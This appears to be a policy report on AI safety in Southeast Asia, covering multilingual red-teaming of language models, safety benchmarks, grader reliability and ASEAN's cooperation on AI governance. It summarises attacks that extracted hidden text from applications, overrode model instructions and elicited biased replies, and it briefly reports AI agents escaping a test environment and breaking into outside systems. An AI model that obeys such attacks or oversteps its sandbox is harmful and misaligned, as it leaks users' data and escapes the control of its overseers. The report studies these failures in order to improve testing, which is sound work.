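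The third defence is that a stricter system would drive away the governments whose conduct matters most. AICHR's meetings offer some support for this. Representatives, including Myanmar's, discuss developments in their own countries, and in September 2025 the subjects included the death penalty, freedom of assembly and human rights concerns at the border between Cambodia and Thailand. Non-interference evidently allows some discussion of sensitive matters, but the published accounts do not show who criticised whom, or whether any government changed its conduct afterwards. Keeping every state involved has some value if the discussion is frank, but it helps the woman whom the software misidentified only if somebody raises her case.

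ASEAN could improve the AI texts without giving AICHR new powers. The commission can already advise other ASEAN bodies on request, so the AI working group could ask it to review the next guide before ministers approve it. AICHR also runs a regular dialogue with national police forces, most recently in January 2026, and could put facial recognition on the agenda. It could start by asking each force to publish which systems it uses, for what purposes, and how a person can challenge a false match. Some governments would refuse, but others could answer without waiting for them.

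## What has testing in the region's languages found?

AI safeguards usually work less well in Southeast Asian languages than in English, though sometimes the reverse is true. In the main tests, the gap ranges from almost nothing to about 30 percentage points, depending on the model and the risk. A model's failure to account for local customs can matter more than the language of the question. Much of the evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced, and few tests cover Khmer or Lao.

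### Why a model can be less safe in Khmer than in English

A language model first learns from text that includes far more English than Thai, Malay or Khmer. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of such requests with suitable answers, and most of these examples are also in English. This training carries over only partly to other languages. A model may understand Khmer well enough to answer a harmful request but not well enough to recognise that it should refuse. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026), Lin Wanxuan of Singapore's IMDA named a shortage of regional training data as a possible cause.

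Many companies also add a filter, a second model that blocks harmful questions or answers, but it often has the same weakness for the same reason.

A model that handles a language very badly can look safer than it is. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a test in Telugu, a south Indian language, some replies were so garbled that an evaluator could mark them as safe. This apparent safety may disappear as the model's Telugu improves.

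Translation can also change the meaning of a test. In the same exercise, an English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", so a model that helped the Malay user was answering a more innocent request. A test translated from English will also have no questions about Thai slurs or about rumours that circulate only in Thailand.

Judging thousands of replies by hand is slow, so researchers often have another language model grade them. That model may be weak in the same languages, and it can miss an insult that a local reader would notice.

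### Singapore's two red-teaming challenges

In November 2024 IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought 54 specialists in language, sociology and culture to Singapore for a red-teaming exercise, in which testers try to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. The specialists came from nine Asian countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. They looked for cultural bias in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya, and SEA-LION, a model from the research programme AI Singapore.

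Each country's team chose the three kinds of bias that worried it most. Malaysia and Singapore both chose race, religion and social class, while Vietnam chose geography, gender and age. The testers wrote to the models as ordinary users would, sending no more than three messages per attempt. They flagged replies that seemed biased, and trained human annotators decided whether each one was biased. In one flagged reply, a model wrote a scene with three Singaporean prisoners and gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one.

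IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) reports that annotators confirmed bias in 49.2% of the 829 flagged replies in English and 67.2% of the 1,380 in other languages. IMDA concluded that safeguards against cultural bias may work less well in languages other than English.

These are shares of the replies that testers had flagged, so they do not mean that two-thirds of a model's answers in Thai were biased. Staff affiliated with IMDA graded the English replies, and each country's own annotator graded those in its language, so some of the gap may come from stricter grading in English. The non-English languages also included Chinese, Hindi, Japanese and Korean. The challenge provides better evidence that biased replies were easy to get, since 86.1% of the confirmed cases took a single message.

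IMDA's second challenge, in January 2026, tested newer models for a different risk, leaks of confidential data. More than 80 testers from 14 countries, including every ASEAN member except Timor-Leste, tried to extract a hidden piece of text from seven simulated applications, among them a shopping assistant and an invoice processor. They worked in English and in one regional language. The applications ran on Google's Gemma 3 or version 4 of SEA-LION. This design largely avoids the problem of grading, because a tester either obtained the text or did not.

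IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) divides the attempts into four categories. In one, the applications did much worse in regional languages, where 52.5% of attempts succeeded, than in English, where 21.6% did. They did somewhat worse in regional languages in another category (58.9% against 48.2%) and about the same in a third (47.3% against 46.3%). In the fourth, which relied on social and cultural cues, they did worse in English (37.6% against 26.3%). GovInsider reported that the applications were "far more secure" in English, but that is true of only one category.

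The regional rates are averages across countries, so a country with few attempts counts as much as one with many. Testers also faced the same seven applications in both languages, so practice in one language may have helped them in the other. An early summary, IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), reports that one tester needed more than an hour to extract data from an application in English but succeeded immediately in Khmer. This is a single case, and the averages show a much smaller difference between languages.

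### The joint tests

Singapore has also helped lead joint testing by the international network of safety institutes. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first round, a small pilot in November 2024 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Later rounds covered languages and AI agents.

In the language round, Vij and colleagues tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Malay was the only one native to Southeast Asia. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions. An AI model graded the replies, then human annotators reviewed them and made the final decision.

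People judged 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. The institutes did not reveal which model was which. Results in the other languages were within about 10–15% of those in English. Protection was weakest against attempts to override instructions, where the share of acceptable replies fell to about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. Japanese has plenty of training data, so scarcity alone cannot explain the weakness. On privacy, results were worse in English than in the other languages.

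The Malay safeguards were generally weaker than the English ones, although models did not consistently refuse more often in either language. A model would sometimes warn the user, or say that it could not help, and then provide what the user asked for. Some Malay replies also drifted into Indonesian, a closely related language.

AI agents did much worse than chatbots. Singapore led the part of the next round on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but risky, such as sending information to one of several people with the same name. Human evaluators passed the stronger model on about 46% of tasks and the weaker one on about 23%. Results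 were slightly better in English overall, but only because of the stronger model.

The danger is probably lower than these pass rates suggest. An agent could fail a risky but innocent task simply because it could not use its tools, and about 30% of innocent tasks in English ended in this kind of failure. The round also provides little direct evidence about Southeast Asia, because it did not include Malay, Thai or Khmer.

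A smaller test by the Singaporean and South Korean institutes covered 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service. Agents sometimes completed tasks correctly but still mishandled the data, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026). Checking only whether an agent completed its task would miss these data-handling errors.

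### How the grader changes the result

In the language round, the AI grader disagreed with people in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, but in 5% or fewer in English and Malay. Most often, they disagreed about replies that began with a warning and then gave harmful content. The AI grader often accepted these replies, while people rejected them.

The AI grader's errors could hide a difference in safety between languages. Suppose people accept 85 of 100 replies in English and 72 of 100 in Japanese. The AI grader's verdict differs from theirs on 19 of the Japanese replies. If it wrongly accepts 16 and wrongly rejects three, it will count 85 acceptable replies in Japanese. If its few errors in English cancel out, the 13-point gap disappears, and an institute that relied on the AI grader would report that the model was equally safe in both languages.

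Only the disagreement rate in this example is a real result; the other numbers are illustrative. If the 19 errors had been split evenly between the two directions, the overall rate would barely have changed. But Vij and colleagues' explanation suggests that the grader was mostly too lenient, in which case human grading would show a wider gap. The grader's errors are less of a concern for Malay, where they could shift the rate by five points at most.

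In tests of agents, the two AI graders disagreed with human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. The AI graders were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human graders. Relying on AI graders alone could therefore rank the languages in the wrong order.

Human grading is also imperfect. Most languages in the joint tests had only a few annotators, and one person graded all the Telugu replies in the language round. Annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

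### Newer benchmarks and the region's own tools

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers can put to any model. *ThaiSafetyBench* (Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues, 2026) put 1,954 harmful requests in Thai to 24 models. Just under half of the requests came from an English test, and the rest concerned Thai life, including local slang, companies and false news stories.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, both released in 2025, were good at rejecting these requests. Most of the downloadable models did worse, although the small regional model SeaLLMs-v3-7B came close to the commercial ones. Larger models were generally safer than smaller ones from the same family. Requests about Thai matters succeeded more often than general requests in Thai, so even a model that knew the language well could miss what made a request harmful.

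The ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact rates of harmful replies. Ukarapol and colleagues used two AI graders, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked the models in almost the same order. But Gemini generally rated fewer replies as harmful, and a Thai reader might disagree with both graders. The benchmark also contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

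*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 models work as safety filters. Native speakers wrote or checked 21,640 samples in English and seven regional languages. On a scale of 0 to 100, the filters scored five to six points lower on average in the regional languages than in English, with Tamil and Burmese the hardest.

The filters scored about 36 points lower on requests that depended on local norms and taboos than on general safety questions. The drop was almost the same in English as in the regional languages, so translating everything into English before filtering would not solve the problem. Part of the drop may come from the scoring method, which gives lower scores when harmful items are rarer, as they seem to be among the cultural prompts.

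Tests that draw on local knowledge also depend on who decides what is harmful. ThaiSafetyBench includes a category for content that might offend or undermine reverence for the monarchy, but its public version leaves out those 65 prompts to comply with Thai regulations. Tasawong and colleagues found that Thai annotators disagreed about whether criticism of the royal family was safe. They added a "sensitive" label for such cases, which is more honest than forcing a choice between safe and unsafe. Without such a label, a government could present political censorship as a safety score.

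Some of the region's developers are making their own models and filters. AI Singapore builds SEA-LION by training existing open models further on Southeast Asian text. Version 4 scored 84.2 on SEA-SafeguardBench when used to filter prompts, compared with 83.8 for Gemma 3, the model it is built on, and 84.9 for GPT-4o. The extra training seems to have made little difference by itself. But when the researchers instructed the models to consider the relevant country's cultural norms, SEA-LION's score on cultural prompts in regional languages rose by 7.3 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 1.5. Some of the researchers work at AI Singapore, so replication by an outside group would be useful.

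*SEA-Guard* (2026), another paper led by Tasawong, presents a family of filters that cover eight languages and are small enough for many companies to run themselves. The filters achieved the best results on the cultural benchmark.

Thailand has Typhoon2-Safety, a small classifier that flags harmful text in Thai and English. SCB 10X, part of the financial group SCBX, released it with its Typhoon 2 language models. Ukarapol and colleagues, most of whom also work for the group, took 19.2% of their benchmark from safety data used to train Typhoon 2, so those models may have been trained on some of the test questions. The researchers also trained a new classifier to reproduce GPT-4.1's classifications cheaply, and it was right 84.4% of the time. Because 79.5% of the examples were safe, a program that always answered "safe" would have done nearly as well.

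The poorest members' languages have the least coverage. The table shows which languages each exercise included, apart from English and Chinese.

| Language | 2024 challenge | Language round | Agent round | SEA-SafeguardBench | 2026 challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesian | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thai | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vietnamese | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
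| Tamil | Online only | No | No | Yes | No |
| Filipino | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Burmese | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Khmer | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Lao | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tetum (Timor-Leste) | No | No | No | No | No |

Tasawong and colleagues left out Khmer and Lao because they could not find annotators who met their requirements. *SEALGuard* (2025) describes a benchmark with 29,604 prompts in each of these languages, but Google Translate produced the translations. The benchmark can reveal large failures, but not whether a Lao speaker would phrase a request that way. Cambodia and Laos sent nine people between them to Singapore's 2026 challenge, so there are some people who could write a better test.

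### What a regulator could do with the results

A regulator could require suppliers to provide results from tests in the languages their customers use. Vietnam could ask for these results in its conformity assessments for high-risk systems. The Laotian health ministry could not learn from the published results whether its medical chatbot was safe in Lao, but they give it good reason to reject a report based only on English tests.

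The ministry could also run a small test itself. If two people each read 300 replies and spent three minutes per reply, the work would take 30 hours and cost $540 at the $18 an hour that Tasawong and colleagues paid their annotators. Pharmacists would cost more, but the main difficulty would be finding them. If 10% of the replies were unsafe, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points. That is precise enough to reject a product that gives unsafe advice 20% of the time, but not to choose between products at 10% and 12%.

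AI graders would make larger tests affordable. A sensible regulator would have people check a random sample in each language, work out how often the AI grader was wrong and in which direction, and correct the result. It would also ask each question more than once, because applications in the 2026 challenge leaked their data in response to the same prompt on some attempts but not others. Some questions should be harmless, to catch products that seem safe only because they refuse too much.

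Finished products need testing as well as the models underneath them. The technology arm of Kasikornbank, a Thai bank, entered an internal staff-benefits chatbot in a Singaporean testing programme. Evaluators tried it in Thai, Thai written in Roman letters, English, and a mixture of Thai and English. GovInsider reported that the chatbot answered one question in Thai by naming particular shares in a way that could pass for investment advice. A general benchmark would probably not have caught this, because discussing shares is harmless for many chatbots. The bank could fix the problem without help from the model's developer.

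Public benchmarks are a poor basis for a legal pass mark because developers can train their models on the questions, and a benchmark's definition of harm may include speech that the law ought to protect. A regulator could instead use public benchmarks to decide what to examine more closely, and keep a private set of questions for its own checks.

Governments could share much of this work. IMDA recommends that policymakers build local test sets and work with others interested in how models behave outside English. Brunei, Malaysia and Singapore could share most of a Malay test, although each would need its own questions about law and custom. Fewer governments could share the cost of testing in Khmer or Lao, so Cambodia and Laos would benefit most from help with training annotators.

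## How does the region work with AI safety institutes and governments elsewhere?

Singapore does most of Southeast Asia's technical work with foreign AI safety institutes, and it appears to be the only ASEAN member in their international network. The other ten members deal mainly with foreign governments, which have offered training, equipment and help with local-language models, but very little testing. ASEAN (2026) lists eleven dialogue partners, including Australia and the United States, and several of them made new promises about AI in November 2026. Governments have also begun to discuss global rules for frontier AI, and Singapore has taken a more active position on these than its neighbours.

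### Singapore's AI Safety Institute

In 2024 the government made Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre Singapore's AI safety institute. The centre had started two years earlier with S$50 million (about $36 million at the time) for research on trustworthy technology. That money was for the centre's research in general, so it is a poor guide to what Singapore now spends on testing AI models. Britain, by comparison, started the taskforce that became its institute with £100 million.

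The staff develop ways to test frontier and generative models for data leaks, cybersecurity threats, fraud and harmful content. They also check whether safeguards work in languages other than English, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. The government agency IMDA organised the red-teaming challenges and handles much of the related policy.

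Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, cited the institute as a model at a cybersecurity conference in Singapore on 13 October 2026. He wanted every country to have minimum safety infrastructure, whether it builds, borrows or buys its AI. Singapore is a more useful example than Britain or the United States for countries that import AI, because its testers spend much of their time on how foreign models behave in local use. But Singapore started with a university that had experienced AI researchers. Laos and Timor-Leste would do better to share a testing team than to each found an institute.

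OpenAI has also highlighted the institute's work in an article on safety standards, which Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, found "encouraging", according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. This suggests that the company takes the institute seriously, but praise from a developer is weak evidence of how good the institute's tests are. Early access to the company's models would be better evidence. The American and British institutes have tested some frontier models before release, by agreement with the developers. Singapore does not appear to have published such a test, and the international language test it helped lead used models that anyone could download.

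### The international network

Ten members launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes earlier that year.

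The new name is clumsy but describes the work well. Members compare measurement methods and run joint tests, including the rounds on languages and AI agents. The network has no inspectors and cannot require developers to do anything.

No other Southeast Asian government appears to have joined the existing network, and neither has ASEAN AI Safe, which would need staff first. Kao said in Shanghai in July 2026 that setting up the ASEAN network "aligns with global calls" for international cooperation on AI safety risks, but he did not announce a plan to join the existing network or send observers to it. Kenya was a founding member, so a country can take part without a large AI industry, though it needs people who can design a test or judge the replies.

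Singapore only partly connects the region to the network. It brought Malay into the language round, but Malay is one of its own official languages, so it had a domestic reason to include it. Most of what Singapore has learned about languages such as Thai and Khmer comes from its own red-teaming challenges. IMDA published the results, so any institute can use them, but there is no public example of an institute changing its tests because of what a Cambodian or Thai tester found.

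Methods spread more easily from Singapore to the rest of the region. ASEAN's 2024 guide bases its approach to human oversight on a Singaporean framework, and specialists from most of the region have practised red-teaming in challenges run by Singapore. IMDA can also put what it learns abroad on the working group's agenda. This helps neighbouring countries, although they have no say in what Singapore studies next.

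### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 Singapore invited AI safety researchers to a meeting at the same time as a large machine-learning conference in the city. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part. They included staff from American developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, academics from China's Tsinghua University, and people from several safety institutes. The outcome, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, appeared in May. It divides the research into three areas:

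- **Assessment** is about measuring risk, for example by finding out whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.
- **Development** is about building systems that reliably do what their makers intend.
- **Control** is about monitoring a system in use and being able to correct it or switch it off.

Each area is meant to compensate for failures in the others. If developers fail to remove a dangerous ability in training, an assessment may find it before release. If the assessment misses it, monitoring may catch the first attempt to use it.

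The participants agreed on which problems deserve study, but did not settle how likely a catastrophe is, how much risk a developer may take, or who should pay for the research. They were not negotiating for their governments, so the document does not commit the United States, China or ASEAN to anything.

The main achievement of the Singapore Consensus was to get researchers from rival companies and rival powers to endorse the same list of research priorities. Few governments could have hosted the meeting, because few are on good enough terms with both Washington and Beijing. The list concentrates on advanced general-purpose systems, so it is closer to the narrow sense of AI safety than to most of ASEAN's work. Research on monitoring could eventually help a bank in Manila notice an AI agent emptying an account, but the Consensus was not written for that purpose.

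### Japan's three agreements

Japan has offered ASEAN more on AI safety than any other partner, at least on paper. It proposed the ASEAN–Japan Co-Creation Initiative for AI on 26 October 2025, the day ASEAN's leaders adopted the declaration on their safety network. An outline from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists joint projects on social problems, help with national AI strategies and laws, and training.

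The Japanese version of the outline, *日ASEAN・AI共創イニシアティブ* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2025), adds support for models suited to local languages and cultures. It also states Japan's own interests more openly. The initiative is meant to make ASEAN members more autonomous in AI, help Japanese companies expand abroad, and bring some of the region's growth into Japan's economy. These aims can coexist, as similar aims did in South Korea's supercomputer project, but a ministry that receives Japanese advice on buying AI should still get a second opinion when one of the bidders is Japanese.

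Ministers at the ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Meeting went into more detail in Hanoi on 15 January 2026. In their *Joint Statement on Promoting Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they promised to deepen work with ASEAN's AI working group on testing, safety benchmarks and evaluation methods, partly through an ASEAN Programme on AI Governance and Safety Testing. They also mentioned a training-focused partnership programme for ASEAN AI Safe, although the network itself had not opened.

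Another task is to map the Hiroshima Process code of conduct onto ASEAN's guide to generative AI. The G7 agreed on this voluntary code for developers of advanced AI in 2023, under Japan's chairmanship. A good mapping would show developers that already follow the code which parts of the ASEAN guide they still have to address. It would also spare small ministries the work of comparing two long documents, but it would not make either of them binding.

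The clearest practical result of the Hanoi meeting was an agreement between Japan's minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, and his Cambodian counterpart, Chea Vandeth, to cooperate on a Khmer large language model, as reported in The Nation's *Japan backs ASEAN’s needs-driven AI development initiative*. Hayashi told reporters that many ministers wanted to avoid "excessive reliance on foreign systems". A Khmer model built with Japanese help reduces that reliance only if Cambodians can maintain it after the Japanese engineers leave. The model will also need its own safety tests, which the project could support by training Khmer annotators, whom researchers have had trouble finding.

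Some of Japan's joint projects are older than the initiative. The Japanese company Kao has been developing a model in Thailand to predict the spread of mosquito-borne viruses, and a Japanese government programme selected that project in 2022. Such work is valuable to public health, but its funding should not count as new money for AI safety.

The newest agreement is the Japan–ASEAN AI Safety and Security Partnership, which Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi presented at the summit in Manila on 17 November 2026. Daily Tribune's *Japan pledges stronger ASEAN ties on security, trade, AI* describes its purpose as addressing new risks from the rapid development of AI. The Japanese government's summary is hardly more specific. Takaichi said that fast progress in AI was creating new weaknesses and that Japan would work with ASEAN to find solutions to urgent problems, according to 日本時事新聞's *日ASEAN首脳会議、「経済強靱性」の共同声明を採択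 首相、南シナ海の威圧に「深刻な懸念」* (2026), a news report based on that summary.

Jiji Press' *ＡＳＥＡＮ会議、日中接触実現せず* reported that the leaders' joint statement also covers the new framework. 72news.ru's *Япония и страны АСЕАН осудили политику экономического принуждения* (2026), relaying a report by the Japanese agency Kyodo, says the partnership involves exchanging information and good practice. None of these accounts mentions a budget, a joint test or access to a model.

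The January statement is therefore still the better guide to what Japan might do on testing. The partnership could help by giving officials a leaders' decision to cite when they ask for money. Japan has an institute in the international network, so it could add Thai or Lao to a future joint test without waiting for Singapore. That would be a more useful first project than another exchange of good practice.

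### What the other partners offer

China mostly offers training and technology. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in Manila on 16 November 2026 that China had agreed to transfer AI technology and provide more training for Malaysia and other ASEAN members, according to the Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad. This is Malaysia's account of the agreement, and it doesn't include a funding amount, number of training places or start date. "Technology transfer" can mean anything from sharing a data centre design to licensing a finished product.

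China also has a centre in Nanning, near the border with Vietnam, for AI cooperation with ASEAN. It concentrates on applications. In Shanghai, Kao spoke of closer coordination with China on standards, training, and norms for safety and cross-border data, but this is still an intention. If this coordination led to common tests, a regulator in Hanoi could use them on both Chinese and American products. But if ASEAN had one set of tests from China and another from the international network, a supplier could choose the set its product was more likely to pass.

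Chinese developers publish capable models that anyone can download, which already gives the region a kind of access that no agreement provides. A university in Vientiane can run a smaller one on its own machines and test it for as long as it likes. It cannot do this with the most advanced American models, because their developers mostly sell access online and can change the model at any time. Criminals can run downloadable models too, which was one difficulty in the Penang example.

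South Korea has contributed the most identifiable money, through the shared supercomputer project. Its safety institute has also tested AI agents with Singapore's. The funding and the safety testing are not yet connected, since the supercomputer is for general research and the joint test involved only Singapore. Anwar said ASEAN leaders had stressed closer cooperation on AI and cybersecurity in their November talks with South Korea and Australia as well.

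In their newest agreement, made on 17 November, India and ASEAN promised to promote safe and ethical AI for assessing disaster risks, issuing early warnings and coordinating responses, as IANS's *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026) reported. They will jointly train disaster officials and support scholarships and technical exchanges. In a region with so many floods and typhoons, a reliable warning system could save more lives than most AI policies. But a system that misses a flood in a district with few sensors is dangerous, and the reported text includes no plan to test for such failures. Officials on both sides still have to choose the first activities.

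The European Union deals with ASEAN as a whole mainly through diplomacy, and its only technical link is with Singapore. In November 2024 the European Commission's AI Office signed an arrangement with Singapore to exchange information, test models together and develop standards. Britain made a similar agreement with Singapore the same month. These arrangements make sense for everyone who signed them, but they add to Singapore's lead over its neighbours.

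The United States funded some of the early research behind ASEAN's Responsible AI Roadmap through USAID, the aid agency it closed in 2025. The United States' newest agreement with ASEAN covers online scams. Its most important contribution for users in the region is commercial, because American companies supply many of the models they use.

The table separates what each partner has funded, started or specifically agreed to from more general promises.

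| Partner | Money or equipment | Training | Shared testing | Mainly an intention so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Joint projects, including a planned Khmer model | Promised to ASEAN officials and young developers | With Singapore, through the network | AI Safety and Security Partnership; benchmarks with the working group |
| China | No sum announced | Promised to Malaysia and others | None announced | Technology transfer; common safety norms |
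| South Korea | About $10 million for the supercomputer project | 160 specialists planned | With Singapore | Closer cooperation on AI and cybersecurity |
| India | No sum announced for AI | Planned for disaster officials | None announced with ASEAN | Ethical AI in disaster management |
| European Union | No sum announced for AI safety | None announced | With Singapore | Cooperation on AI governance |
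| United States | Past research funding | None announced for AI safety | With Singapore, through the network | Anti-scam principles |

No partner appears to have offered ASEAN access to frontier models before their release, and governments rarely control that access. All the shared tests so far have gone through Singapore. The other members' cooperation with foreign governments has so far consisted of learning to use AI and, occasionally, to write policy about it.

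### The turn to global rules

The first government-level Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN General Assembly had agreed to hold it in 2025, when it also set up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI. Summarising the outcome, Kao said the dialogue's success should be judged by what governments did before they met again in 2027. The dialogue cannot impose rules, but unlike the network of institutes, it includes every ASEAN member.

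A series of incidents then made the subject more urgent. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI agent had also got into an Australian government portal for health statistics (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). The Australian case is more troubling for Southeast Asia because the government affected had no part in building the system and no control over the test.

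On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland published a call for control of frontier AI models. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, signed it with the EU and about 20 other states, among them Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and South Africa. The leaders made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
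- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, report serious incidents to one another, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating" an international institution to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability.

The declaration calls for mandatory testing, but it creates no duty for any company until a government passes a law. It calls on states only to explore the idea of an institution, according to the wording quoted in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The newspaper later described the declaration as a call for "binding" international oversight, which is too strong.

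The newspaper also called Singapore the only Asian signatory. That is right only if Asia excludes the Gulf, because The Independent Singapore's *Singapore to sign joint statement on AI safety with 21 other nations* lists Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. It still means that no other ASEAN member signed at first. Nine more countries soon followed, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, which does not name them, so another Southeast Asian state could be among them. Neither the United States nor China was on the list.

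The second request matters most to the poorer members of ASEAN. A health ministry in Laos can do little to verify a developer's safety claims, but it could use a trusted outside evaluation. In Singapore, Gill proposed minimum standards for AI testing, similar to those in accounting, and certified independent auditors. These could let a small ministry rely on an audited safety report, as a small investor relies on audited accounts without being an accountant.

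On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. According to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026), he wanted common rules, testing standards and potentially a new institution. Several heads of AI companies had just called for slower development. Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026) reports that Balakrishnan thought it was too late to ask for a pause while the United States and China were accelerating, and that institutions able to set safeguards and standards would help more.

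A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and regular meetings of its members, who can add firmer duties later in protocols. The best-known example is the UN climate convention of 1992, which states could join without accepting any fixed limit on their emissions. The first limits came in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which entered into force in 2005.

This design makes it easier for cautious states to join, and it resembles ASEAN's habit of agreeing on principles first. But it can be slow. In the climate example, thirteen years passed between the convention and the first binding limits, whereas AI models now change substantially within months. A convention also binds only the states that join. The United States signed the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty but never ratified it, and Indonesia, which has a large tobacco industry, did not sign. An AI convention without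 the two countries that host most frontier developers would have the same weakness, and pressing for institutions instead of a pause would not fix it.

As a smaller step, Singapore has also proposed that interested countries start a pilot for reporting AI incidents, so that countries and companies can learn from each other's. Wong made the proposal at an online meeting of leaders on 28 October (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). The pilot is modelled on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents. For example, if a nurse in Vientiane caught a dangerous dose recommended by a chatbot before a patient received it, a report through the pilot could alert hospitals elsewhere before anyone was hurt.

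Aviation is a useful comparison, but it had decades to build its system for reporting and investigating safety problems. Airlines and pilots report mistakes partly because many reporting schemes protect them from punishment. A treaty also obliges states to investigate serious accidents. An AI developer that reports a near miss today may worry about lawsuits and its share price. A trial could show what protection companies need before they will report honestly. It would also need someone in each country to receive the reports, a modest requirement that some ASEAN members do not yet meet.

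Singapore's officials have kept these proposals compatible with different national laws. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, wanted countries to agree on how to evaluate models, when extra safeguards should apply and how to share information about incidents, without having to regulate AI in the same way. Vietnam could keep its AI law under such an arrangement, and Singapore could keep its voluntary frameworks.

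### Objections from Washington and caution in Tokyo

The United States opposes giving this work to global bodies. At the same conference as Gill, the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that cybersecurity could not be left to international institutions with "slow-moving, bureaucratized deliberation", and that he wanted "trusted and willing partners" to shape it instead. Cairncross was talking about cybersecurity, not AI safety as a whole, but his argument applies to both. It has some force, because a body that needs everyone's agreement would be of little use in the first hours after an AI agent attacks a hospital.

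Speed matters less for other tasks, such as agreeing on how to test a model in Thai. A slow process that includes Thailand will probably produce a better test than a quick one that leaves it out. A coalition of willing partners would also probably choose countries that already have something to contribute, so Singapore would have a good chance of being invited, while Laos and Myanmar would have almost none.

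Senior American and Chinese officials pledged on 20 September to hold further talks on AI safety. If the two governments agreed on tests or limits, that could do more for Southeast Asia than a convention without them, but ASEAN members would not be part of the negotiations.

Japan's position is less clear. On 9 November Takaichi joined an online session of a meeting on AI security hosted by France. She warned about AI in cyberattacks and about loss of control, called international cooperation essential, and said that Japan hoped to host an AI summit soon, according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). But Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* that Japan did not sign the closing document. Eight days later she presented the new partnership to ASEAN.

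Japan led the Hiroshima Process, so its decision not to sign one text does not mean that it rejects all international rules. The decision does fit a preference for voluntary codes and partnerships that Japan can shape. ASEAN members can work with Japan on testing and with Singapore on a convention at the same time, but Japan, their most active partner on AI safety, may not support the treaty that one of their members has proposed.

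### Who speaks for the other ten?

Ten ASEAN members are outside the network of institutes, and no one has a mandate to represent them. Singapore takes part as a national government. Wong signed the September declaration for Singapore, and Balakrishnan made his proposal in Singapore's national statement to the General Assembly. ASEAN's consensus rule would have made a joint position on either very hard to reach within a few weeks.

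Singapore's interests only partly overlap with its neighbours'. Teo argued in New York, as she had in Jakarta, that most countries cannot build the most advanced AI themselves. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI须受人类掌控 新加坡支持加强前沿AI监管*, she said they should get help adapting it to their own languages and needs, and Singapore shares its experience through the Forum of Small States, a group at the UN. Few governments in the region would object to that help, but officials in Indonesia and Thailand want more control over the technology itself. Singapore also hopes to attract AI companies, so it may prefer gentler rules than countries that only buy their products.

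The ten countries can speak for themselves at the UN, where each has a vote in the General Assembly and can send a delegation to the next Global Dialogue. But they may not be able to say much about testing. Timor-Leste's officials, for example, are still working through the remaining criteria for full ASEAN membership and are unlikely to have someone to spare for a technical debate about evaluating AI agents.

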